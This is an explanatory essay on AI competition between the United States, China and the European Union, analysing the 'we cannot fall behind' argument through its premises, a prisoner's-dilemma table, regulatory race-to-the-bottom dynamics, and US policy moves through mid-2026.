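# AI competition between the United States, China and the European Union, and the argument that "we cannot fall behind"

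## The three rivals and the argument about falling behind

The United States, China and the European Union (EU) compete to develop artificial intelligence (AI), secure the chips it runs on and put it to use. Politicians and company leaders in all three places often defend fast development and light regulation with the falling-behind argument, the claim that a country must not slow or tightly regulate AI because a rival would then take a harmful lead.

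Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, made the argument on 15 September 2026, when he told reporters that there could be no moratorium on AI development because "then we will lose our edge to China", with serious consequences for national security (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*). He was responding to an unusual request from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Amodei had published an essay three days earlier proposing that developers slow down, and the four biggest AI labs had endorsed slowing (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). Johnson had already warned on television that weekend that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*).

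Johnson opposed a halt imposed by Congress, but he favoured independent auditors and more transparency from developers, and he said companies could slow down voluntarily. Others have used the same reasoning against much milder measures. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) recounts how supporters of a ten-year ban on AI regulation by US states warned in 2025 that the country would lose the race to China without it. Congress did not enact the ban. Someone who uses this argument against more rules has more to prove, since an audit does not obviously delay a developer as much as a halt does.

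### The rivals and their technology

American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Another American company, Nvidia, is the leading designer of AI chips. Private investors supply most of the money. Several of these companies are racing one another to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do more or less any mental task a person can.

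Most of the money goes into compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips) needed to train and run AI models. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Running the model then takes more computing each time someone uses it. American data centres now deploy hundreds of thousands of AI chips and approach a gigawatt of power, according to Kyle Chan's testimony to a committee of Congress, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026).

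China has strong developers but too few advanced chips. According to Chan, models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI trail the best American models by several months or more. Part of the reason is American export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking tools or models to named countries or firms. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022 and again in 2023. Chinese factories also cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. They use older machines and pattern each wafer several times, which spoils more chips and raises the cost of the rest. Chinese developers have responded by designing models that use compute more efficiently. American companies also accuse several of them of distillation, which means training a model on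 the outputs of a stronger model to copy some of its abilities.

Many Chinese companies release open-weight models, which means they publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter the model. On a podcast from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, former White House official R. David Edelman compared using a closed model to eating at a restaurant, and an open model to being handed the recipe (Hass, 2026, *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*). Edelman acknowledged that the comparison slightly overstates how open some models are, because their developers publish the weights but not the training data. The practical difference is still large, because the owner of a closed model can cut off a customer, whereas a company that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it on its own machines.

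The European Union has a single market of about 450 million people and, since 2024, a binding AI law, the AI Act. It has few frontier developers, of which the French company Mistral is the best known, so European businesses depend heavily on foreign models. At the Munich Security Conference, Edelman heard that Europeans were very anxious that Washington might switch off the American models, and that they also doubted the safety of relying on China. These concerns make technological sovereignty appealing, meaning a state's ability to build or obtain key technology without depending on a foreign power. Other countries want it too, and Chatham House (2026), the British foreign-policy institute, found more of them developing their own AI capabilities for fear of dependence. Meanwhile, GIGA (2025), a research institute in Hamburg, noted that the EU signalled a move towards deregulation around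 the Paris AI summit of February 2025.

### Five premises

Statements like Johnson's leave most of their reasoning unstated, and academic critics have tried to reconstruct it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies four assumptions behind the view that a country should race: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it alone can dominate everyone else, a country's security depends on who controls it, and some rival is racing or probably will. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, starts from the case for deregulation and finds three assumptions: speed yields a durable lead, rules seriously slow innovation, and the country ends up safer on balance. Neither list fully covers the argument as politicians use it, but together they suggest five premises.

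1. A lead in AI brings large and lasting power. Both adjectives matter, because an advantage that rivals copy within months may not be worth much sacrifice. In the most ambitious version the leader gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a superiority great enough to take control over all others.
2. The rival is close enough to take the lead. A country far in front could afford to lose some time. (For a country that is already behind, as China and the EU are in frontier models, the premise becomes that the leader is still within reach, or that the distance will soon be too great to make up.)
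3. Caution slows the cautious side. This is true by definition of a moratorium on development. For audits, disclosure rules or safety testing it is a claim about facts.
4. The rival would not slow down too. It might refuse outright, or promise restraint and cheat.
5. Losing the lead is worse than the risks of haste. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, count three such risks: that the rival wins the race anyway, that the race sets off a war, and that people lose control of the AI they have built.

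Game theory helps explain why the conclusion needs all five. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the racing view as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. Each cell below gives the country's own payoff first and the rival's second. The numbers only rank the outcomes from best (4) to worst (0).

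| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The country holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| The country races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing earns the country 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and earn 2 each, when they could have earned 3 each if both had held back.

The argument for racing depends on each of its premises. If a lead brings little power, or brings it only briefly, winning alone is hardly better than mutual restraint and being beaten is hardly worse, so a country has little reason to race. If the rival is too far back to catch up, the country can hold back without ending up with the 0. If caution costs no speed, the country doesn't have to choose between the two rows, because it can be careful and fast at once. If the rival would match the country's restraint, the choice is between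 2 for both and 3 for both, and restraint is better. And if haste is more dangerous than second place, the 2 for a mutual race drops below the 0 for being beaten, and a country should let a reckless rival go ahead alone.

The premises can be more or less likely, which makes the argument harder to refute than this exercise suggests. Someone who sees only a modest chance that China will overtake the United States may still want to hurry if being overtaken would be permanent. Opponents of hurrying can argue the same way from a modest chance of permanently losing control of AI. Much of the disagreement is about which of these two disasters is more likely.

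Johnson would let companies slow down by choice, but a voluntary slowdown by all the leading labs would delay the United States by as many months as a compulsory one. His position is consistent if companies would speed up again as soon as China drew near, while a law would keep them waiting. That is a defensible objection, but it concerns how slowly Congress works rather than China's edge.

Doubting a single premise can completely change the policy. Hal Brands of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, takes the rivalry with China seriously, but argues in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) that a slowdown is possible if Washington makes a serious effort to secure matching restraint from Beijing. Chinese commentators also distrust the other side. "No company will actually slow down," the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told the state-run Global Times.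 Its article, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), reported that Chinese experts saw the American calls for restraint as a way to hold China back. Each side can therefore cite the other's expected behaviour as a reason not to stop.

### What a country can be behind in

Being "behind" most often means that a country's best AI model scores lower than a rival's on tests of skills such as reasoning and coding. It can also mean having fewer chips or being less able to make them at home. A third sense is military. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, telling a congressional subcommittee that victory goes to the country that most quickly integrates new technology "into war-fighting". On that view, a country could have the best model and still lose because its armed forces were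 slow to adopt it.

Adoption matters outside the armed forces too. Chinese policy mostly pursues what economists call diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use across an economy, as distinct from its invention. Beijing's "AI Plus" initiative aims to build AI into manufacturing, health care, education and government services, and Chan told Congress that AGI is not Chinese policymakers' goal. Lastly, market share is itself ambiguous. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, but American companies earn far more from their models.

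A country can easily be ahead in one of these respects and behind in another, so an argument can go wrong by confusing them. A pause in training new frontier models would hold back a country's best models, but its hospitals and factories could go on adopting existing ones. Strict rules on AI in hiring or medicine would slow adoption but leave the training of new models almost unaffected. Someone who opposes the hiring rules because China might build a superhuman AI first is therefore confusing adoption with model development. Chan, speaking on Hass's podcast, objected to the idea of a single AI race for much this reason, saying that it "flattens everything".

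### Security and prosperity

The argument also changes with the kind of harm people fear. In Johnson's security version, a rival with better AI could threaten the country itself through cyberattacks, superior weapons or, at the extreme, outright domination. Some who hold this version add the moral claim that the world would be better off if democracies got to AGI first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate the two claims, because a race can serve a nation's interest without serving anyone else's, and the moral claim also requires a belief about how the winner would behave.

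In the economic version, a country that falls behind loses income and becomes dependent on others. Its productivity is lower, industries grow up elsewhere, and its businesses pay foreign suppliers for a technology they need. This version is the main one in Europe. Abiri notes that the European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 committed the EU to becoming a global leader in AI and stressed the EU's competitiveness. The fear here is of a regulatory race to the bottom, or of being the one country that refuses to join it, more than of a single catastrophe. In such a race, countries weaken their rules one after another to avoid losing industry to laxer rivals.

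Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not call economic competition a race. They argue that a race has a finish, whereas a country that falls behind economically may catch up later, so there is no such thing as a "GDP race". If they are right, the economic version of the argument needs a separate reason to think the country would stay behind, such as customers who cannot easily switch suppliers or talent that moves away for good. But the dangers it has to outweigh are smaller, because its advocates usually want lighter rules on companies that sell or use AI, which is less dangerous than rushing towards AGI.

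In practice governments mix the two. Stefka Schmid and colleagues at PEASEC, a research group at the Technical University of Darmstadt, found that economic and security interests are entangled with a desire for status, and that innovation is treated as a contribution to national security. In *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025) prefer the term "geopolitical innovation race" to "arms race" for China, the United States and the EU. Europe's fear of losing access to American models is hard to classify as either economic or security-related, because it concerns both a commercial service and what a foreign government might do with it.

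The sections on each rival's case set out who holds which premises. The later section on the size of the gap covers how close the rivals are and how much a lead is worth. The sections on regulation and on slowing down alone cover whether caution slows a rival down, and the section on agreements covers whether the others would slow down too. The section on the case that racing is itself the danger weighs losing the lead against the risks of haste, and the section on investment adds the financial side.

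## Competitiveness in Tallberg et al. (2023) and the World Bank report (2024)

Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, propose a research agenda. Five of the six are political scientists and one is a legal scholar, and they set out what researchers should ask about international AI rules: how the rules come about, and whether they are just and democratic. Appaya and Ng (2024), in *Global Trends in AI Governance*, wrote for governments instead. Theirs is a World Bank staff report that offers policymakers, especially in developing countries, a set of regulatory tools to choose from. (A disclaimer notes that its views are not necessarily the Bank's.)

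Both texts treat competitiveness as a side issue, but their scattered passages on it are relevant to two premises of the falling-behind argument: that caution slows the cautious side, and that a rival would not slow down too.

### How a race to the bottom works

Tallberg et al. (2023) briefly describe a regulatory race to the bottom in a passage on autonomous weapons. They note that China's AI development plan treats AI as a "leapfrog technology" that can raise national competitiveness. They reason that states with less regulation might gain an edge in developing such applications, so strategies like China's could start a race to the bottom.

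1. Both countries require a safety test that adds six months to the development of each new product.
2. One country drops the test. Its companies now launch six months earlier and win customers and investment.
3. The other country drops its test too, so as not to lose the industry.
4. Companies in both countries launch at the same time again. Neither country has kept an edge, and nobody has tested the products.

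Each government responded sensibly to what the other had done or might do, and both ended up worse off. This is the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, except that countries can play it one rule at a time and hardly notice the cumulative change. The dilemma also explains why Tallberg et al. (2023) suggest that every country could gain if international cooperation created a level playing field. A country that commits to the test along with its rival gives up only an advantage it would soon have lost.

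People who worry about a race to the bottom and people who worry about falling behind both believe that laxer rules bring an advantage. They disagree about the remedy because the first group thinks the rival would accept common rules and the second doesn't.

The sequence can also stop if the test takes two weeks instead of six months, if customers prefer products that have passed it, or if the second country keeps its test and refuses to admit untested products. A large market can realistically refuse them. Tallberg and colleagues note that the EU is trying to use its market power to turn its AI Act into a global standard, as it did with its data protection law, the GDPR. Small countries lack that power, and Appaya and Ng warn that big technology companies may choose to comply only with the rules of their largest markets. Restricting market access doesn't help with weapons, the case Tallberg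 and colleagues had in mind, because an army doesn't need its rival's permission to use them.

Appaya and Ng describe a second way a race to the bottom can happen. Firms move their most harmful activities to places with weak rules, and poorer states come under pressure to lower their guardrails to attract foreign investment or encourage local innovation. Here governments compete for companies that could go anywhere, whereas in the first version each government helps companies it already has. The remedy is the same, but many more countries would have to join, because a single country with lax rules could take in risky activities from all the others.

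### Safety, weapons and who wants common rules

Tallberg and colleagues are also concerned about race dynamics, the pressure on competitors to accept more risk because the gain from being first is large. They compare AI with nuclear technology, where being ahead of others brought large benefits, and warn that a similar race could lead international actors to overlook safety and build dangerous applications. This can happen without any change in the law, since a developer in a hurry can cut its own testing short. Identical rules in every country would therefore not be enough unless somebody also enforced them. The warning comes from an earlier research agenda by Allan Dafoe, and Tallberg and colleagues don't develop it into a model. (Others have, and the section on racing as a danger covers their work.)

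These pressures may be stronger for some uses of AI than for others. In national security, Tallberg and colleagues see an apparent zero-sum logic, in which one state's gain is another's loss, and they connect it with the military AI arms race that many policymakers and scholars describe. They suggest that this logic may apply less to civilian AI, where regulation could benefit every side. For example, patients in Boston lose nothing when a hospital in Shanghai diagnoses cancer earlier. If they are right, the argument that "we cannot fall behind" is harder to answer when it concerns security than when it concerns the economy.

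Commercial and military AI share much of the same technology. In *Global AI governance*, a policy paper on the obstacles to international cooperation, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) stress that AI is dual-use, so a technical breakthrough can bring both economic and military benefits. China openly pursues both through "military-civil fusion", the transfer of technology between the two sectors. A government that fears a rival's army therefore has reason to fear its commercial laboratories too, and zero-sum thinking extends to products that were never meant for war. Commercial and military AI are easier to separate for narrow applications, such as a hiring tool, than for frontier models.

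Whether states would agree on common rules also depends on what drives them, and Tallberg and colleagues offer three kinds of explanation.

- **Power.** Strong states shape international rules to suit themselves, and they may refuse a deal that benefits everyone if it benefits a rival more. This is the only explanation that the paper applies to the three rivals by name. It could account for the military emphasis in the United States, which set up a National Security Commission on AI, and in China, which plans to integrate AI into its armed forces. The EU's power lies in its market.
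- **Interests.** States create international institutions to solve problems they share, for example that none of them can see what the others are doing or trust their promises. On this view the United States and China might accept inspections because each wants to know what the other is building.
- **Ideas.** Norms and beliefs change what governments want. Tallberg and colleagues cite research that found considerable convergence among national ethical standards for AI, and early findings that civil society groups helped bring fundamental rights into EU policy.

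The first explanation weakens the case for a shared interest in a level playing field. A country has little reason to give up lax rules if it expects to win under them, or if it is behind and sees them as its best way to catch up. The second case is one reading of a leapfrog strategy. Tallberg et al. don't resolve this, and they write cautiously about the common interest.

### The World Bank's tools and the fear of over-regulation

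Appaya and Ng address the opposite worry, that governments will over-regulate young AI industries and stifle innovation. They advise keeping rules in proportion to the risk, and they tell policymakers that the empirical relationship between regulation and innovation is "highly unclear". This caution is fair but thinly supported. A footnote cites a United Nations press release about digital welfare systems and one working paper. The section on whether regulation reduces competitiveness covers the empirical studies.

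They also argue that rules can help an industry, because clear obligations let companies plan and invest with confidence and fair competition gives newcomers a chance against established firms. Appaya put this more strongly in *The AI governance balancing act*, a World Bank blog post about the report, denying that governance and innovation are "zero-sum" and stating that regulation fosters innovation by building trust. The report's evidence doesn't justify that much confidence. If the relationship is highly unclear, a government can't assume that a new law will either help or hurt its industry.

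A good deal depends on the kind of rule. Appaya and Ng compare four tools.

| Tool | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Industry self-governance, such as company ethics codes | Can directly affect how companies build products; costs the state little | Not binding; companies can shop around for the most permissive principles |
| Soft law, such as national principles and technical standards | Flexible; can bring countries' rules closer together | Principles are often vague; rich companies can dominate standard-setting, and an international standard takes about three years |
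| Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision for a limited time | Give regulators evidence about how rules work in practice | Expensive to run; participants get a head start and an apparent stamp of approval |
| Hard law | Legal certainty, a level field and firm bans on unacceptable uses | Slow and costly to write; can become outdated |

Three of the four approaches can favour some companies over others. Large firms have the staff to sit on standards committees, sandbox participants reach the market first, and vaguely worded laws hurt startups that can't afford much legal advice. A law can therefore leave a country's biggest AI companies as competitive as before while making it harder for other companies to replace them. Lobbyists and politicians who say that regulation damages "competitiveness" rarely specify whether they mean that of the biggest companies or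 of their potential replacements.

### When to regulate, and whose law to use

Appaya and Ng also describe a timing dilemma, often known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, governments can't predict its uses and risks well enough to write good rules. If they wait until it is widespread, businesses and institutions will have come to depend on it and will be harder to change.

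The European Union ran into the first difficulty with its AI Act. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and legislators had to amend it significantly at a late stage when generative AI, which produces text and images, became popular. Even the amended law may soon be outdated. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic" risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and Appaya and Ng point out that developers may learn to train equally powerful models with fewer.

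Britain shows how a government can delay legislation without learning much in the meantime. The British government considered new legislation premature and relied on voluntary testing, to which eight leading AI companies had agreed in November 2023. By April 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute had in most cases gained access to models only after their release, and only Google DeepMind had offered a form of earlier access. Appaya and Ng conclude that a "wait and see" policy may work only if the law requires companies to be transparent.

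Their general advice is to revise regulation often and consult widely. Rivalry makes this harder. It speeds up development, which leaves less time to learn about a model before the next one arrives, and a government that regards its AI companies as strategic assets will be more reluctant to restrain them.

Appaya and Ng warn governments against copying another jurisdiction's AI law to save time. The EU's AI Act was a political compromise designed to harmonise rules across 27 countries, and it builds on European product-safety and consumer law. A country without that background could take on the costs of the law without the institutions that make it work. But if every country writes its own law, companies must comply with dozens of different ones, which Appaya and Ng say disproportionately burdens startups. They hope that international coordination and shared technical standards will let countries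 tailor their laws without creating this burden.

### Competitiveness in the country examples

The report's annex describes how individual countries combine these tools, and several entries concern competitiveness. For the United States, Appaya and Ng list export controls on advanced chips as a form of AI governance, although the controls restrict what a rival can build and do nothing to make American AI safer. In China, Shanghai and Shenzhen passed regulations in 2022 to promote the local AI industry, as part of a pattern of local experiments to attract AI investment. Both cities' regulations also call for ethics committees to oversee AI development and carry out audits. This does not fit the idea that places competing for investment must remove oversight, though the report doesn't record how strict the committees were.

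Two other entries describe a lack of clear rules as an obstacle. India's 2018 AI strategy identified the lack of formal data regulation as a key barrier to large-scale adoption. The British government recognised that a patchwork of rules with little central coordination could hold back innovation. The annex has no entry for the EU, the most heavily regulated of the three rivals, so it provides no evidence of how the EU has fared.

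Appaya and Ng treat regulation as only one of the things a successful AI industry needs. They count reliable electricity, fast internet, compute and skilled workers among the foundations, and cite India's plan for a public-private computing system with more than 10,000 graphics processors as an example. A country without these foundations would probably gain little by loosening its AI rules.

### Where the evidence stops

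Tallberg et al. (2023) and Appaya and Ng (2024) agree that uncoordinated national rules invite a race to the bottom and that cooperation could leave everyone better off. Tallberg et al. are mostly concerned with great powers and how rivalry affects international rules, while Appaya and Ng write for a government that wants an AI industry and doesn't want to drive it away. Military rivalry barely features in their report.

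Neither text measures a race to the bottom or tests the falling-behind argument. A test would have to establish whether governments loosened their rules after rivals did, and whether companies or investment then moved. The figures they cite suggest that rule-making has increased. Tallberg and colleagues cite a Council of Europe inventory of AI governance initiatives from 2015 to 2021, with 154 from national authorities and 166 from international organisations. Appaya and Ng cite a Stanford University count of 31 countries that had passed at least one AI-related bill since 2016. But many of the initiatives were not binding, and the counts don't measure how strict the rules are, so countries could be passing more AI laws while still competing to make them weak.

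Other scholars have added more about politics than about measurement. Roberts and colleagues argue that states are especially likely to fail to cooperate on AI because they see it as a source of competitive advantage. They list American chip controls, Chinese industrial policy and the EU's pursuit of "digital sovereignty" as responses to that belief. They don't think such policies necessarily prevent cooperation, but they find that talk of an "arms race" has damaged trust, particularly between the United States and China. At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in 2023, a Chinese delegate said that American export controls undermined the prospects for global governance.

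Because so few countries can build or regulate advanced AI, Roberts and colleagues suggest that a deal between China, the EU and the United States might be enough to contain the main risks. They see little consensus on what such a deal should include, and recommend strengthening existing institutions over founding a central one. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, also prefer a network of institutions, arguing that it can keep up with the technology.

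Roberts and colleagues also observe that some industry figures have used the arms-race framing to ask for both more public funding and less domestic regulation. This suggests a third route to weaker rules, in which a government loosens them out of fear of a rival, whether or not the rival has loosened its own. In their 2025 campaign, which Abiri recounts, supporters of the proposed ten-year ban on American state AI laws invoked China. China already had binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI.

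## The case for winning first: the United States government and its supporters

Donald Trump's administration made winning at AI a national goal in its first week. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order that Trump signed on 23 January, made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, the economy and national security. Trump had already revoked his predecessor Joe Biden's order on AI safety. The new order required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and, as far as the law allowed, to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of dominance. It also gave them 180 days to write an action plan.

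The order doesn't mention China, and it assumes that dominance brings the benefits it lists. The White House gave its reasoning in July, in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which says that the country with the biggest AI ecosystem will set the standards the rest of the world follows, and will gain economically and militarily. The plan compares this to the space race, which is an odd choice because reaching the Moon first gave the United States no hold over the Soviet Union. The reasoning better fits the market for computer operating systems, where a winner tends to keep winning because everyone else has already built on its product.

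### What the leader gains

Vice President JD Vance had made the commercial half of the case to foreign leaders at an AI summit in Paris that February. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he promised that American AI would remain "the gold standard" and that the United States would be the "partner of choice" for countries and businesses adopting it.

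Suppose a foreign hospital system runs on American chips and models. Its engineers learn American tools, its suppliers make products that work with them, and switching to a Chinese system becomes expensive. American companies then make technical choices that others have to follow, and the revenue helps pay for the next generation of models. This matters to the argument because rivals can often match a model within months, but a short technical lead can become a lasting commercial one if customers don't switch.

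Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win by publishing the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. Leavy, who supports Trump's position, thinks China is already ahead on open models. People downloaded Qwen, an open Chinese model, three billion times in six months, though downloads can overstate adoption because one developer can download a model many times for free. Developing countries are also quickly adopting Chinese AI. The administration shares this worry. Its Action Plan, included in AGORA's database of AI policies as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), describes open models as possible global standards with "geostrategic value" and asks the government to encourage American ones.

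The plan's opening pages develop the military half of the case less fully, but the plan directs the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to keep comparing how far the security services of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries have adopted AI, and to adjust their own efforts accordingly. The plan treats slow adoption by large organisations, rather than a shortage of good models, as the main obstacle to getting the full benefit of AI.

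Supporters also make a moral claim. In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that if cautious regulation ruins Western technology companies, autocratic governments will fill the gap and gain more influence over what people around the world can say. R Street sees pluralism, privacy and civil rights at stake, as well as market share. The argument is weak where it assumes that American dominance would protect those values, because that depends on how American companies and governments use their power.

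### Why rules should wait

Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He argued that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents".

The second objection is that startups can't afford the legal work that big companies can. Vance cited the GDPR, which he said imposes endless compliance costs on smaller firms and leads some to block European users. He promised to keep "big tech, little tech" and everyone else on a level playing field.

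The strength of this argument depends on which companies a rule covers. A general data protection law applies to almost every company that handles personal data, but a safety test for frontier models alone applies to a handful of developers, nearly all of them very rich. Startups that build on those developers' models never have to take the test. Leavy replies that rules like the ones Amodei proposes could stop American companies from publishing the open-weight models that small firms use. Amodei's proposals include inspectors, tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a model if something goes wrong, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once others have downloaded it.

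David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, goes further and questions the motives of companies that ask for rules. In October 2025 he publicly accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture", in which an industry, or part of one, gets the state to write rules for its own benefit. Anthropic would find strict safety requirements easier to meet than a new competitor would. But the rules could still be good, because a law can suit a large company and protect the public too. Companies that lobby against rules also have money at stake.

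Supporters want the state to hold back and expect the companies to catch dangerous models, with voluntary help from the government. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, points out that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, already tests frontier models before their release. OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models voluntarily since 2024. The institute warns that a government with the power to refuse permission could use it to extract political concessions, for example by demanding to know why a model disagrees with federal policy. This is perhaps the best argument for the voluntary approach, because it can persuade people who don't much trust the companies, as long as they trust officials even less.

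Neither Vance nor the Action Plan dismisses safety altogether. The Daily Signal's *Vance Outlines Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025) quotes Vance's assurance that his approach didn't mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". The plan acknowledges that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer, and proposes research to fix this. It attributes slow adoption partly to distrust, complicated regulation, and a lack of clear standards for governing AI and reducing its risks. If this is right, some rules would help the United States compete by speeding up adoption.

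### Overriding the states

Since Congress has passed no general AI law, the administration's main target at home has been the states. In a social media post of 8 December 2025, Trump argued that the country needed "only One Rulebook" and that its lead over all other countries wouldn't last if 50 states took part in rules and approvals. The National Law Review's *Trump's December Surprise Takes Aim at State AI Laws* (2025) reproduces the post.

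Supporters first tried to get a ten-year ban on state AI regulation through Congress, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it from a budget bill. Three weeks later the Action Plan proposed a weaker measure, under which federal agencies would consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding discretionary AI funding. States could still pass "prudent laws" that don't restrict innovation too much.

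On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the White House had delayed an earlier draft after it leaked and many members of Congress, including Republicans, objected. The final order directed White House advisers to work with Congress on a single federal framework that would override state laws, and added limits on that framework that the draft had lacked. It also required the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* named the broad laws of Colorado and California as the most likely targets.

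A president can't repeal a state law, so the administration has sought help from the courts and Congress. In March 2026 it sent Congress four pages of legislative recommendations. Pillsbury, another law firm, reported that by early June the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and a bipartisan group had circulated a draft bill. The bill is much narrower than the ten-year ban of 2025. It would override only certain state laws, for a limited time, and would create a federal framework in return.

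The argument about competition with China is weak against some of these state laws. Colorado's law addresses algorithmic discrimination, so it might slow the adoption of AI but not the training of frontier models. Trump's complaint about 50 separate approval processes is easier to defend, because a national company might have to satisfy all of them, regardless of what each one covers. But a single federal law would solve that problem whether it was strict or lax.

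### The China argument in lobbying

Companies were using the argument in Washington before the Action Plan appeared. In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for the plan, citing competition with China to support two requests. It asked for relief from state AI laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government, and for the freedom to train models on copyrighted material without paying the authors. It warned that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American ones couldn't.

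Leading the Future, a group of political committees, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. The group promised to oppose policies that would let China gain superiority in AI. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a safety law for frontier models. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

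The argument may still be right, and executives who dislike regulation can also sincerely fear China. But that dislike is a reason to check, each time, whether the rule in question would affect the competition with China.

### Trump's position in September 2026

The argument came up again in its simplest form when Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026. Asked whether the industry should slow down or face tighter rules, Trump replied that the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way. He called critics "very negative forces" who brought up scenarios that wouldn't happen, but he also wanted "guardrails". *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), published in the Chinese state-run Global Times, relayed these remarks from Reuters. House Speaker Johnson took much the same position that weekend.

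Trump wrote on social media that month, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" He then told the United Nations that his administration rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026). The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that the American delegation had already rejected global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty" at a summit in India in February, where it had also gone to sell American technology.

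Trump's slogan is a very strong version of the first premise, that a lead brings large and lasting power. It leaves out what counts as winning and what happens to a country that comes second by three months.

### The government steps in

By then the administration had already moved away from its own argument. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with a striking ability to hack software, and the White House began to treat frontier models as a security problem. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took on an "outsized" role in AI policy, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security.

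Trump signed the resulting order on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens with a refusal to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation" and then sets up a procedure for reviewing models:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop a classified test of how well a model can attack and defend computer systems.
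2. The head of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Their developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.
4. The government helps choose those partners, who get early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a mandatory licence. A May draft allowed up to 90 days of access, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The weakness, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is that a major developer could decline to take part.

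Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute in New York, describes the measure as a chaotic ban on use by foreigners. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw both models for all users, including Americans. They returned on 1 July.

OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The company also said that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The government approved a broad release on 8 July.

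The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* explains why critics reject the word "voluntary". Under a licensing system, a company needs permission before it can sell. No law required OpenAI to wait, but the company had just watched the government take a competitor's products off the market. The centre is left-leaning, and Adam Conner, who wrote the paper, clearly distrusts Trump, but people closer to the administration's general outlook reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-of-centre Foundation for American Innovation, had already described the June order as an involuntary licensing regime in disguise.

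Just Security, a law and policy journal, counters that the administration couldn't lawfully create a permit system without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. This limits what the order can do by itself. But the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, so the threat to other companies didn't depend on the order.

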